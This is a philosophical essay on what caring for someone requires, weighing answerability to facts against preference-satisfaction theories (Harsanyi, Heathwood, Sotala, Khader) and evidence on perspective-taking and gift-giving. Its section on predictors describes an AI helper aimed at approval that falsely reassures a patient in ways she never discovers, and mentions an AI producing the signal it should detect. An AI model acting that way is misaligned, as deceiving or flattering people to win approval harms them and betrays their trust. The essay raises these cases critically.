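Suppose a loving father's six-year-old daughter starts wheezing. A doctor diagnoses asthma, and the father gives her an inhaler every evening, exactly as instructed. In fact she has breathed in a plastic bead, and the inhaler doesn't help.

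If care requires being right, then a father who acts on good evidence but treats his daughter for the wrong problem isn't caring for her. That seems absurd, because he has done what any good parent would do. But being right still matters, because the girl needs somebody to take out the bead that is the real problem, and her father would be horrified to learn that he had been treating the wrong thing. He wanted good evidence only because it's usually the best way to find out what is wrong with her.

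Kropf discusses a similar case from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. Sally, who is pregnant, has very good reason to think her fetus will come to harm unless she takes a certain pill, but the pill is in fact harmful. It is wrong for her to take it if what she ought to do depends on the facts, and wrong for her not to if it depends on her evidence. Kropf thinks we can say whether Sally can answer for what she did without resolving this. She can say she was convinced the pill would protect her child, and other people can accept that. This seems right, although her explanation doesn't help the child.

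Now suppose three weeks pass and the girl is still wheezing. Her father could go back to the doctor, or he could carry on with the inhaler because the doctor said it was asthma. On the first evening, we couldn't have told a father who would go back from one who would carry on, since both had the same evidence and gave the same medicine. We can see which of them was open to correction only when the treatment fails. The father must also be careful about how he judges success. If the girl hates the taste of the inhaler, she may learn to hide her wheezing from him, and he'll think she is getting better.

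A carer who refuses to hear bad news shows more clearly that someone can have good evidence without being open to more. Marta looks after her father, who has had treatment for cancer. He looks well and has a good appetite. When a letter arrives with his latest scan results, she puts it in a drawer unopened because she can't bear to read it. Suppose the scan is clear. Then Marta is right to think he is recovering, and all the evidence she has seen supports her. But she would have carried on in the same way if the letter had said the cancer was back. We can fault her only for how she treats evidence that might show she is wrong.

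Being open to correction isn't enough, though. A woman might treat her son's high fever with a herbal tea she saw in a video. She would stop at once if anyone told her he needed a doctor, but nobody does, because she hasn't asked. She is willing to be corrected, but her son needs her to go and find out whether she's wrong.

It's reasonable to ask helpers to act on the best evidence they can get, to look for signs that they are wrong, and to change what they do when they find them. How hard they should look depends on what is at stake. Someone who brings his sister the wrong cake can learn of the mistake from her reaction, but someone giving medicine should check that it is the right one beforehand. Checking can also burden the person it is meant to help, as when nervous parents wake a healthy baby every hour to make sure she is breathing.

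### The swindler and the torturer

A person can meet all these requirements without caring for anyone. A swindler who courts a lonely widow online, for example, learns when her husband died, which songs make her cry, how much money she has and how she sounds when she is becoming suspicious. He is usually right about her, and when he is wrong, he notices faster than her children would and changes his approach. He tracks her situation more closely than many loving people track each other's, and he uses what he learns to take her savings.

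A torturer may also track his victim closely. He watches her breathing and stops before she loses consciousness, because he wants her awake.

Spivak accepts that tracking is not enough. He imagines an AI system that looks after the servers it runs on, and says the system would have to want the servers to be okay, so that damage to them bothers it. Fixing the server should be easier for the system than finding some other way to stop being bothered. Marta's case went wrong here too. The letter frightened her because she loves her father, but she found it easier to close the drawer than to find out how he was.

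Spivak also says that care is not the same as goodness. His example is Hitler, who cared about a Germany without Jews. Spivak argues that this care was bound to fail on its own terms, because Jews were not holding Germany back, and care that rests on a false understanding can't bring about the possibility it aims at. Even if this explains Hitler's case, it doesn't explain the swindler's, since he understands the widow well and gets the money.

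The swindler lacks concern for the widow. For Darwall, caring for a person means wanting her good for her own sake. The swindler may want the widow to be happy this week, since happy people are generous, but only for the sake of the money. If misery made her more generous, he would make her miserable. In *Giving a Damn*, Joseph Rouse draws a similar contrast between "narcissistic intentionality", in which a creature notices things only as they bear on its own needs, and love, which lets the beloved change the lover's sense of what is possible. The swindler fits the first description, because the widow can change his tactics but not what he wants from her.

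Helm's work helps explain what "for her own sake" involves in practice. Helm understands caring through patterns of emotion that make rational sense together. If Ana's friend is afraid before the biopsy, it makes sense for her to be relieved if the result is clear and distressed if it isn't. It would be strange for her to be indifferent. Her emotions are all about how things are going for Ana, and they direct her attention and actions. The swindler has emotions about the widow too. He worries when her daughter visits and is relieved when the transfer goes through, but this pattern only makes sense if we suppose that he cares about the money.

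The torturer is harder to exclude because, if he is a sadist, his emotions are about how his victim is doing, and he enjoys it when things go badly. So being attuned to a person's well-being takes more than having emotions that vary with it. The carer has to be glad when the other person does well and moved to help when she does badly. An exhausted nurse may feel little by the end of a night shift, but it would be unfair to say she has stopped caring. Caring is a pattern that can survive some gaps, and she may well lie awake the next day thinking about a patient.

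Someone who is concerned for another person still has to follow the facts. Marta is concerned for her father, and the woman with the herbal tea is concerned for her son, but both lack the knowledge to care for them well. The swindler has that knowledge and lacks only the wish to care.

### Couldn't a good predictor do all this?

Someone who thinks helpers should go by predicted responses could object that good predictors revise their beliefs too. Suppose a predictor tells Ana that her lump is harmless, and she comes back six months later, furious, with a diagnosis of cancer. The predictor would learn from this, and a better one would have foreseen her fury and sent her to a doctor. The objector could then ask what answerability adds if a predictor looks far enough ahead and corrects itself often enough.

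Whether a predictor is answerable to Ana's situation depends on what it counts as a mistake. If it aims at her approval, it has made a mistake only when she responds in a way it didn't expect. Suppose it falsely reassures her, she is grateful, as predicted, and she dies suddenly without learning that anything was wrong. The predictor then has nothing to correct. Greater accuracy doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse, because a very accurate predictor would be good at telling which falsehoods Ana will never discover.

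The objector could give the predictor a better target, such as Ana's health, or what she would want if she knew all the facts. That would close much of the gap. Spivak would answer that the new target is another objective, which may also be wrong. But the objector could make the predictor uncertain about its target and have it ask Ana questions, as some AI researchers have proposed. Revising a goal would then look like another kind of prediction.

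If the predictor aims to predict what Ana will say, it may be able to influence what she says, much as the computer in Spivak's example produced the heartbeat it was supposed to detect. If it instead aims to work out what is good for her, and would reach a different conclusion if the facts were different, it is answerable to the facts. It is no longer relying on her predicted response, so it isn't a counterexample.

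A good reply must therefore show that a helper can be wrong about Ana's good even if none of her responses, now or later, would reveal it, and that the helper has reason to look for such mistakes. It can't rely on predictors being rigid. Ana's sudden death is one such case where a mistake would go unrevealed. Showing that no predictor could ever care would require the further claim that wanting someone to be well is more than predicting and acting in the right ways. Spivak suspects that it is, but says he doesn't know how to specify what is missing.

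The reply must also say what Ana may ask of the predictor. If it booked her a doctor's appointment without telling her, she could demand to know why it hadn't asked, even if it had known for certain that she would agree.

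## What satisfying a preference involves

Getting what you want is different from feeling that you have got it, and the main defenders of preference satisfaction care about getting it. Critics sometimes assume instead that anyone who wants to satisfy people's preferences must give them whatever will please them.

### A life that goes as the person wants

Their theory is about well-being, meaning how good a life is for the person who lives it. In its simplest form, which Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, it is good in itself for people to get what they want and bad in itself for them not to get it. Most defenders add that stronger desires count for more, and they usually count only what people want for its own sake. On that view, someone who wants snow only because she is going skiing gains nothing from a snowfall if she has to cancel the trip.

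The philosopher Peter Railton gives a reason to accept something like this theory. It's hard to believe that we could benefit a woman by giving her things she wouldn't care about at all even if she were rational and knew all about them. The theory can also explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for everybody, since nearly everybody wants them. And if a rare man had no interest in friends, it isn't obvious that finding him some would do him any good.

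In his essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi defends "preference autonomy", the view that a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate test of what is good or bad for that person. He later gave the example of Peter, a gifted young man who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer might think Peter has misjudged his abilities, his job prospects or how long his interest will last, and Peter would agree that these were mistakes if he discovered them. But if the observer says that mathematics is simply the more valuable subject, and Peter doesn't want to choose his career on that basis, Harsanyi can't see what argument would show that he should.

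Harsanyi, however, doesn't count everything a person asks for. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he describes Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A would treat it best, but Ron's actual preference is for medicine B, which is useless against his type of pneumonia. His informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A, and Harsanyi thinks this preference reflects Ron's true interests. Harsanyi also sets aside preferences that aren't really the person's own, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands, or a taste someone pretends to have because it is fashionable. When he adds up everyone's good, he leaves out preferences based on sadism, envy or malice, because goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Kittay, writing on care ethics, similarly limits which wants carers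 should meet.

### Sotala's account of love

In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, Kaj Sotala tries to explain why anyone would be moved to help in this way. He starts with people's everyday ability to roughly simulate what others want. Because of it, two people who have to carry a table across a room usually know without speaking who should take which end. He suggests that love adds a reward to this simulation.

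One of Sotala's friends collected ball-jointed dolls. The dolls didn't interest him, but he liked to think of her having them on display, and he would have enjoyed telling her about one she might like. If she had lost interest in dolls, he would have wanted to know, so he could be a better friend to her. A flatterer wouldn't want to know, as long as she kept smiling when he mentioned dolls.

People also simulate each other without love. Sotala imagines one of the table carriers as a despot and the other as his servant. The servant works out what the despot wants and takes the longer walk, but the servant may only want to avoid punishment. In that case, fooling the despot into thinking he had got his way would suit the servant just as well.

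Sotala's evidence is mostly introspection and everyday examples, and he offers the idea as a hypothesis, partly because he hopes AI systems could acquire the same motive. He grants that people often mispredict what others want. He also says that simulating his friend enjoying a new doll makes him happy. But if the thought of her satisfaction rewards him, a false thought would reward him too, and he would have a motive to avoid hearing that her collection had burned. Marta left her father's scan results in a drawer for much the same reason. To describe love, the hypothesis must include the helper wanting the actual friend to get what she wants. Sotala's wish to be corrected suggests that he wants this.

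### Four things a helper might aim at

Another of Harsanyi's characters, Jack, is a heavy smoker. After much soul-searching, he decides that he should quit and seeks medical help, but he can seldom resist the urge to smoke. Suppose also that Jack thinks nicotine patches are useless but would ask for one if he knew how much they would help him. He is out with a friend who smokes, and he feels the urge to smoke too.

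| What the friend aims at | What she does |
|---|---|
| what Jack says he wants | keeps her cigarettes in her bag |
| what Jack would choose right now | offers him one |
| what Jack would choose if he were informed | tells him that patches would help |
| the reaction her help will produce | tells him that one more can't hurt |

Jack's statements and choices are both evidence of what he prefers, but either can mislead. He might have talked about quitting only to please his doctor. When he reaches for a cigarette, that may show a strong urge but little about his priorities. Harsanyi thinks Jack's request for medical help shows that he genuinely prefers to quit. But he would also accept that a drug user who had considered the facts carefully and decided to carry on genuinely preferred to do so. He points out that most dying patients would presumably want to stay on their painkillers, yet Freud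 refused strong ones in his last illness because he would rather be in torment than unable to think clearly. A helper who gave every patient what most patients want would have given Freud drugs he didn't want.

Jack's reaction to the help is different, because the friend can produce it by saying something false. If she tells him that one more can't hurt, he may be grateful all evening, but he will be no closer to quitting, which is what he wanted.

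### Getting what you want and feeling that you have it

On the standard theory, a desire is fulfilled when what the person desires comes about. The person doesn't have to know about it or feel anything. A father who wants his daughter to be safe while she is travelling has what he wants if she is safe, even if he lies awake worrying. If she has been in an accident and nobody has told him yet, his desire is unfulfilled, even if he feels at ease.

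Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known test of whether this difference matters. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back, and once inside you won't remember plugging in. Nozick asks whether you would enter it for life. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), people who refuse mainly say that they want to do things in the actual world, not just seem to do them.

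Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, retells a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that involves no science fiction. Two businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, thriving companies and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had been stealing from the firm. The two men's lives felt exactly the same, so if well-being is only a matter of how life feels, their lives were equally good for them. But if it is a matter of getting what you want, the deceived man did far worse, because he wanted his family to love him and they didn't. Harsanyi similarly says that people don't want to live in "a fool's paradise", and adds that doing so is dangerous because we base important decisions on our beliefs.

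Experiments have made philosophers less confident about these cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of the people Weijers asked would not plug in. But about a third of those who refused had ignored the terms of the story, for example by worrying the machine would break down. Many people also seem to prefer whichever life they're already in. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in a machine, only 13% chose to leave for reality, though his sample was small. When Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, 55% chose pleasure over reality for her.

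This is a problem for the argument that, because most people refuse the machine, contact with reality must be good for everybody. It is less of a problem for the preference theory, which depends only on what a particular person wants. If somebody really wants the machine, the theory implies that she would be better off inside it. But the experiments give helpers a reason for caution, because someone who says she would always want the truth may partly mean that she doesn't want her life disturbed.

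Weijers also objects that the businessmen's two lives contain the same pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt that pleasure is all that matters should pick the honest one to be safe. He offers a case in which the deception brings some benefit. Jenny and Fred are happily married atheists, and Jenny loves their long talks about what is wrong with religion. Fred secretly converts. He keeps up the talks because she enjoys them, and his new faith makes him a more attentive husband. They die together in a balloon accident, and Jenny has had a happier marriage than she would have had if Fred had stayed an atheist.

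To say whether Jenny's life went better, a preference theorist would have to know what she wanted. If she mostly wanted lively evenings and a devoted husband, she got both. If she wanted Fred to share her convictions, she didn't get that, because he was only pretending to. Fred took care that she never found out about the pretense, so he never learned which of these mattered more to her. He could predict her enjoyment very well without knowing whether he was giving her what she wanted.

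Some defenders do require awareness. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that people think is fatal, hoping strongly for a cure, and never hearing that the stranger recovered. It seems odd that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Heathwood therefore counts only the fulfilments that a person is aware of. A drawback is that an affair a husband never discovers would then do him no harm. Even on this version, believing that a preference is satisfied isn't enough. A man can't be aware that his wife is faithful unless she is, so the deceived businessman still misses a benefit that the undeceived one has.

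A helper who is serious about satisfying preferences therefore has to find out both what the person wants and whether the world is that way. Ana wants to be healthy, and telling her that a dangerous lump is nothing doesn't make her healthy. Sometimes a person only wants a feeling, such as relief from a headache or a good cry at a film, and then producing the feeling does satisfy the preference. In most other cases, a preference theorist has as much reason as a care ethicist to object to a helper who gains the person's approval without satisfying the preference.

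### When the preference rests on a mistake

Ron's pneumonia is an easy case for Harsanyi because Ron wants medicine B only as a way to get well. Heathwood gives a harder case, in which he craves a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so the theory seems to imply that he should have it.

The usual reply is that he wouldn't want the pie if he knew about the allergy. Heathwood prefers to reply that eating the pie would be good for him in itself, but would frustrate many of his other desires, such as to go hiking and not to feel sick, so on balance he is better off without it. This reply doesn't require guessing how knowing about the allergy would change his desires, which is an advantage because many people know exactly what a food will do to them and still want it.

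Satisfying a person's informed preferences may also fail to benefit them. James Griffin, who takes such preferences seriously, admits that he'd want many different things if he fully appreciated what was on offer. But he says it would be no favour to give him caviar now, before he has learned to enjoy it. Railton avoids this problem by asking what an informed Griffin would want for the actual, uninformed Griffin, who would probably be happier with something else. Heathwood objects that the informed Griffin might despise his ignorant counterpart and wish him ill. We could require the informed self to want only what is good for the actual one, but then our explanation of a person's good would be circular.

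That is a serious fault in a definition, but a helper can still use Railton's question. An Ana who understood oncology might want to read every line of her pathology report. She might also want a friend to explain it slowly to the actual Ana, who is frightened and has never heard most of the words in it.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

People who can't get what they want sometimes stop wanting it. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* describes how the social theorist Jon Elster, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used this fact against utilitarians who aim at preference satisfaction. Elster was interested in sour grapes, where a person decides that what he can't have wasn't worth having. Sen and Nussbaum were more concerned with people who learn to put themselves last. In *Adaptive Preferences*, the philosopher Serene Khader says people have adaptive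 preferences when they perpetuate, or content themselves with, their own oppression and deprivation.

Suppose a woman has eaten last in her household since she was a girl, always with the smallest portion, and says that her portion suits her. If her preferences determine what is good for her, a helper who brings her more food seems to do her no good.

A defender can first ask whether she really prefers the small portion. If asking for more would start a fight, her silence shows only that she prefers a small meal to a fight, not that she prefers it to a large meal. And if she has never been well fed, her preference is uninformed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the similar case of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He turns down work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery because he has no conception of either life, so his choice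 is weak evidence that staying is best for him.

These replies cover many real cases and show that a preference theorist needn't treat contentment as proof that someone is doing well. But suppose the woman eats well for a year at her sister's house, understands what hunger has done to her health, and still thinks it right that she should eat least. The theorist could accept that the small portion is best for her, which is hard to believe. Or he could adopt a stricter test, on which a preference counts only if the person could have formed it without a lifetime of being told she matters less. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that making the test stricter in this way makes it easier for policymakers to override what people actually want.

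Khader opposes calling such women incapable of choosing for themselves. She argues that defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy makes us especially likely to discount what deprived people say about their own lives, which outsiders often misjudge anyway. She defines adaptive preferences by their effect on well-being, and her conception of well-being allows for cultural differences. In her book on women's empowerment, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she argues that public institutions should intervene through a "deliberative perfectionist approach", which combines an idea of human flourishing with discussion among the people it is meant to help. Under this approach, an aid worker who thinks the woman is badly fed must still ask her what should change. Terlazzo objects that Nussbaum's account, which also judges preferences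 against an idea of the human good, fails to show people one of the two kinds of respect they are owed.

### Preferences the helper has created

The deceived businessman's wants went unmet, but a helper can also meet someone's wants by changing them. *The Desire Machine* describes minor neurosurgery that makes you desire everything that actually happens. You go back to your old life, where nothing frustrates you, and become lethargic because there is nothing you want to change. Nobody has lied to you and you have everything you want, so insisting on the truth doesn't rule out this kind of help.

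Helpers can do this without surgery. A carer who is tired of taking an old man for walks might mention the cold, the traffic and the neighbour who fell every day until he would rather stay indoors. She then satisfies his preference by keeping him in.

A defender could judge the change by what the man wanted beforehand, which was to go out. But *The Desire Machine* points out that almost any change of desire looks bad by this standard, including a child's giving up the hope of becoming an astronaut. If we judge by what he wants afterwards, the carer did well, but so does the machine. A defender could instead approve of changes that make a person's desires fit together better. The paper replies that adults' desires are hardly a more coherent version of the ones they had at five, and that somebody with no desires would have a perfectly coherent set. It proposes that satisfying a desire benefits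 a person more when the desire is fitting, meaning that its object is worth that person's wanting. This rules out the machine, but it also gives up the idea that a person's own preferences are the only test.

Parfit suggested looking at what people want for their lives as a whole. He imagined a drug that would make you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which you could always satisfy at once. Few people would accept the drug, though it would give them a fulfilled desire every day for life. Defenders can extend the idea to how people want their preferences to change. Someone who signs up for a course on opera wants to come to like opera. The old man never asked anybody to cure him of wanting walks, and he would probably have been angry if he had noticed what the carer was doing. This seems to be the best reply, since it lets us condemn what she did without deciding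 for him whether walks are worth wanting. It doesn't help with young children, who have few views about what they'd like to want later and whose parents shape their wants every day.

### Would a care ethicist do anything different?

Harsanyi describes two ways to work out what someone would want if informed. The helper can ask which option would best serve what the person already cares about. She can also look at what other knowledgeable people value, while allowing for anything unusual about this person, such as great difficulty in making friends. A careful carer infers needs in much the same way. Both the helper and the carer would send Ana to a doctor if her lump were hard and fixed, and both would find out how much singing matters to her before recommending an operation that might damage her voice.

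They could still disagree about why these things are good for her. Harsanyi thinks friendship is valuable to us because human beings want it, and that it would have no value in itself for creatures who disliked company. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks we want friends because we can see that friendship is good. This disagreement matters a great deal in philosophy, but someone on either side could still invite a lonely neighbour to dinner.

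The two approaches differ more clearly when people want things for others. Suppose a mother knows what will happen if she stops taking her heart medicine, and stops anyway to pay her son's school fees. Harsanyi counts concern for others among a person's genuine preferences, so on his theory the sacrifice may give her what she most wants. Someone who cared for her could admire the choice and still think it was bad for her. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* makes the related criticism that Harsanyi's use of informed preferences counts some people's welfare more than once. The son's schooling would count as a benefit to him and again as a benefit to his mother. Heathwood replies to part of this problem by adding up all of a person's fulfilled and frustrated desires. Even if the mother does what she most wants, years of illness could frustrate so many of her other desires that her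 life goes worse overall.

Strange preferences are another test, but they don't neatly divide preference theorists from care ethicists. John Rawls imagined a gifted person who wants above all to count blades of grass. If she is fully informed and not neurotic, a strict preference theorist will say that counting grass is the best life for her. A care ethicist who thinks in terms of flourishing might worry about her. But Noddings wanted the mathematics teacher not to be disappointed in a boy who honestly rejected mathematics, so she might well leave the grass-counter alone too.

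In practice, the biggest difference may be that Noddings's carer has to find things out by talking with Ana, while a helper guided by informed preferences does not. Nobody can observe an informed preference, which Harsanyi calls a theoretical construct, and a helper could construct one for Ana without ever speaking to her. If she objected, the helper could always say that she would agree if she knew more, and it's hard to see how Ana could prove otherwise.

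Harsanyi guards against some of this by separating what is good for people from what we may force on them. He thinks coercion is justified only if someone would otherwise suffer utterly intolerable damage or seriously harm innocent bystanders, but that we may refuse to help people do what we think is bad for them. He says he has no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink and no right to forcibly stop him from drinking. Noddings would probably agree with both points, but she would also want to sit with the man and ask how he has been.

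## Why helpers should listen to what people say about themselves

One objection to basing care on a person's actual situation is that the helper usually decides what that situation is, and can then overrule the person while claiming only to follow the facts. If a helper says that Ana has a need she doesn't feel, for example, it's hard for Ana to prove the helper wrong.

### Who says what a person needs

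John Stuart Mill gave the best-known reason for leaving this judgment to the person herself. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. Outsiders who interfere have to rely on generalisations that may be false, and they may misapply even true ones. Mill compared finding a suitable life to finding a coat that fits, which requires either a tailor who makes it to measure or a whole warehouse to choose from, and he doubted that finding the life was any easier.

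In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant says that we can benefit another adult only according to his own idea of happiness, not by forcing ours on him. He makes exceptions for young children and the insane, but not for cases where the helper simply knows more. Suppose a man pays for his brother to study law because he wanted to be a lawyer himself. If the brother wants to bake bread, Kant would deny that the fees have done him any good. But Kant also lets us refuse people things we don't think will make them happy, even if they disagree, unless they have a right to them. Harsanyi likewise thought we may refuse to buy an alcoholic a drink.

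The philosopher Uma Narayan describes how helpers have abused this power on a large scale. In "Colonialism and Its Others" (1995), she points out that colonial powers claimed to rule for the good of their subjects, whom they described as childlike and in need of guidance. This talk of care helped people in the colonising countries believe they were doing right. Narayan thinks care ethicists are correct to emphasise needs and relationships, but she wants them to worry about who defines these. Mill himself defended colonial rule as good for its subjects. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and *On Liberty* withholds its protection from people he called barbarians because, he argued, despotism may improve them. His argument about knowledge should have protected Indian farmers too, since an official in London knew far less about their circumstances than they did.

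Disputes over needs also happen inside welfare states. In "Talking about Needs" (1989), the political philosopher Nancy Fraser observes that almost everybody agrees that homeless people in a cold climate need shelter, but they disagree about whether that means a warm grate, a bed in a hostel or a permanent home. She also describes how activists in the United States started shelters for battered women, whom they saw as victims of male violence who needed refuge, housing, jobs and childcare. When cities began to fund the shelters, professional social workers arrived and began to describe the women's needs differently. They increasingly treated the women as clients with psychological problems, although the women had the same injuries as before.

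Some disabled writers reject the word "care". Jenny Morris, a disabled British researcher, argued in "Care or Empowerment?" (1997) that the practice of caring had led people to see disabled people as powerless. She and others in the independent living movement define independence as control over the help one gets, not as doing everything for oneself. A man who can't dress himself is independent in this sense if he hires an assistant and decides when the assistant comes. If an agency puts him to bed at eight because the shift ends then, he lacks that control, even if the staff are kind.

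### What disabled people say about their lives

Disabled people often disagree with the common view among outsiders that a serious disability makes for a bad life. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) report on semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. The interviewees connected a good life with balance between body, mind and spirit, and with their relationships. This was a qualitative study, so the percentage is a weak guide to disabled people in general, and nearly half did not rate their lives so highly. But the finding is evidence against assuming that life with a serious disability must be miserable.

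Gerhart and colleagues (1994) found a clearer gap between outsiders and insiders, according to a summary by Not Dead Yet (1999), a disability group that campaigns against assisted suicide. Among people with high-level quadriplegia, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought their own would be if they became quadriplegic. The group also cites a study that compared 190 physically disabled people with 195 others and found no difference in life satisfaction, frustration or mood. Not Dead Yet chose these studies to make a point, and the emergency staff may have been picturing the terrible first weeks after an injury, which are mostly what they see. Even so, a doctor who relied on her own dread to judge whether a patient would want to live could easily get it wrong.

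Tom Shakespeare, a sociologist quoted in The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014), suggests that a person may adapt by finding another way to do something, such as wheeling to the shops instead of walking. He suggests she may also cope by changing her expectations, so that someone who once wanted a ten-mile ramble is now content with half a mile.

Like the woman who always eats last, the rambler may be coping with having less. But nobody is keeping the rambler from the other nine and a half miles, and she may enjoy her half-mile as much as she once enjoyed the ten. Her rating is good evidence of how her life seems to her, but not that she has everything she needs. If the lift in her building breaks, she needs someone to repair it, even if she would have rated her life nine out of ten that morning.

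### Guessing and asking

A helper who imagines what the other person's life is like may not close this gap. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments in which participants read emotions from faces, spotted fake smiles, or guessed what their partners thought of various films, jokes and activities. Overall, participants who took the other person's perspective did slightly worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Of 336 people given a description of a set of such tests, about 68% had predicted that taking the other person's perspective would make people more accurate.

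The last experiment compared imagining with asking. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors used any method they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about either all the statements or half of them.

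| What the predictor did | Predictions exactly right, out of 20 | Predictions they thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| used any method | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| asked about half the statements | 6.35 to 7.43 | 13.53 to 14.45 |
| asked about all of them | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Asking clearly helped, but only with statements the couple had discussed. The difference between the first two rows could be chance, but when measured by how far off the predictions were, imagining was reliably worse than using any method. Imagining raised the number of exact hits in one earlier experiment with similar statements but not in another. So the evidence shows that imagining doesn't reliably help, and it gives only weak support to the idea that it does harm.

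Unsurprisingly, asking people questions helps you predict their answers. Eyal and colleagues compare it to students asking their teacher for the answers before an exam. But they were surprised that people who had asked were hardly more confident than people who had guessed. Both groups thought they had done much better than they had. A husband who has misread his wife for ten years may therefore see no reason to ask her what she thinks.

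Two other experiments suggest what a helper should ask about. In one, people tried to guess how somebody felt about a series of pictures. They did much better when they saw the pictures than when they watched the person's face, although they greatly overestimated how well they could read the face. So Ana's friend may learn more about how Ana feels by finding out what the doctor told her than by studying her expression. In the other experiment, people predicted how they would feel about an event. They were more accurate when they heard from someone who had already been through it than when they knew the details of the event, though they expected the opposite. Emergency staff who want to know what quadriplegia would be like should presumably ask people who have it.

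### Presents

Gift-giving is a low-stakes test of the same question, because many people want to surprise their friends, many of whom would rather get what they asked for. *Give Them What They Want* (Gino and Flynn, 2011) reports five studies in which recipients appreciated gifts they had requested more than gifts they hadn't. Givers expected recipients to appreciate both equally. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Give Them the Gift They're Expecting* describes a laboratory version in which some givers chose a gift from the recipient's list and others chose their own at a similar price. Recipients found the requested gifts more thoughtful and more personal. Givers predicted recipients' reactions better when the recipient had named one particular gift instead of supplying a list.

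The result about requests deserves less weight than five studies would normally carry. In 2025 Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project that asked her collaborators where the data in their joint papers came from, lists the data for all five gift studies as Gino's, though it does not vet the answers it receives. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with the gift data, but no one else seems to have directly replicated the studies.

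Other researchers support the broader claim that givers misjudge what recipients want. In *Exploring gift gaps*, Freling, Moore Koskie and colleagues (2024) pooled 153 effects from 114 studies and found a persistent gap between how givers and recipients evaluate gifts. The gap was larger for sentimental gifts and between friends. However, their analysis covers many kinds of mismatch, so it doesn't replicate the specific finding about requests.

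*Why Certain Gifts Are Great to Give but Not to Get*, a review of this research, proposes that the gap arises because givers think mainly about the moment of exchange, while recipients think about how valuable the gift will be once they own it. In Science News' *Here's how to give a good gift, according to science*, gift researcher Julian Givi gives the example of someone with $50 to spend, who tends to spend $10 of it on nice wrapping when the recipient would rather have a $50 present. Givers also dislike buying only four of the eight plates on a wedding list, though couples mind this less than givers think. In both cases, givers choose based on how they predict the recipient will react when opening the gift. They would buy the four plates if they thought about what would be useful to the couple a year later.

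### Two ways of coming to care

Putting yourself in another person's place can still be worthwhile, since it tends to increase empathy and a sense of connection even when it doesn't improve accuracy. When I do this, I ask what I would want in your situation and try to give you that. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another’s Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, contrasts this with starting from someone I already care about, noticing that you are like her in the ways that matter, and so wanting for you what I want for her.

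Schwitzgebel finds the second route in Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. Mengzi thought that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. Schwitzgebel points out that they would feel this without first imagining being the child. Mengzi also advised a brutal king who had spared an ox from sacrifice because he couldn't bear its frightened look, and had ordered a sheep sacrificed instead. Mengzi told the king that if he could feel for an ox, he could care for his people.

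The first route, imagining what you would want in the other person's place, can mislead you when your tastes differ. If you love cherry pie and your friend hates it, you shouldn't bake her one for her birthday just because you would want one. You could imagine having her tastes, but you would have to know them already, so you may as well make the chocolate cake she likes. And there may be no fact about what treat you would want if you were a prize-winning poodle. The psychologist Daniel Batson, quoted on The Virtue Blog, adds that your own memories can mislead you too. If you got over a break-up quickly, you may become impatient with a friend who is struggling with hers.

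Schwitzgebel prefers extending concern from someone nearby over taking another person's perspective, partly because it begins with concern for somebody else. He also has some evidence that it works better. In an online study, participants read one of 90 arguments for giving to charity and could then donate from a $10 bonus. Those who read one of the eight arguments that asked them to take another perspective gave $3.29 on average, compared with $3.43 for the other arguments, with no detectable difference. Those who read one of the six that extended concern from someone nearby gave $3.86, compared with $3.38 for the others. But a coder picked out those six after the study, so the result is only suggestive.

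Schwitzgebel admits that extending concern also involves risky inferences, such as assuming that all four-year-old girls would enjoy Clue because your sister does. Narayan's colonial officials present a worse problem, because they extended a parent's care for a child to the people they ruled, along with a parent's authority. Schwitzgebel could rightly reply that the comparison was false because those people were adults, but the officials thought they had noticed a similarity. However someone comes to care about a stranger, she still has to find out what the stranger is like.

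### Testimony as evidence

A defender of truthful care can accept almost all of this, because the findings show a problem with guessing, not with seeking the truth. The couples in the last experiment could guess wrongly only because there was a fact about what their partners thought, and asking brought them closer to it. The emergency staff seem to have been wrong about something too. Narayan's criticism is so damaging partly because the colonisers' picture of the people they ruled was false. Fraser doesn't think all accounts of a need are equally good. She would judge them by how fair and inclusive the discussion behind them was, and by whether accepting them would disadvantage some groups.

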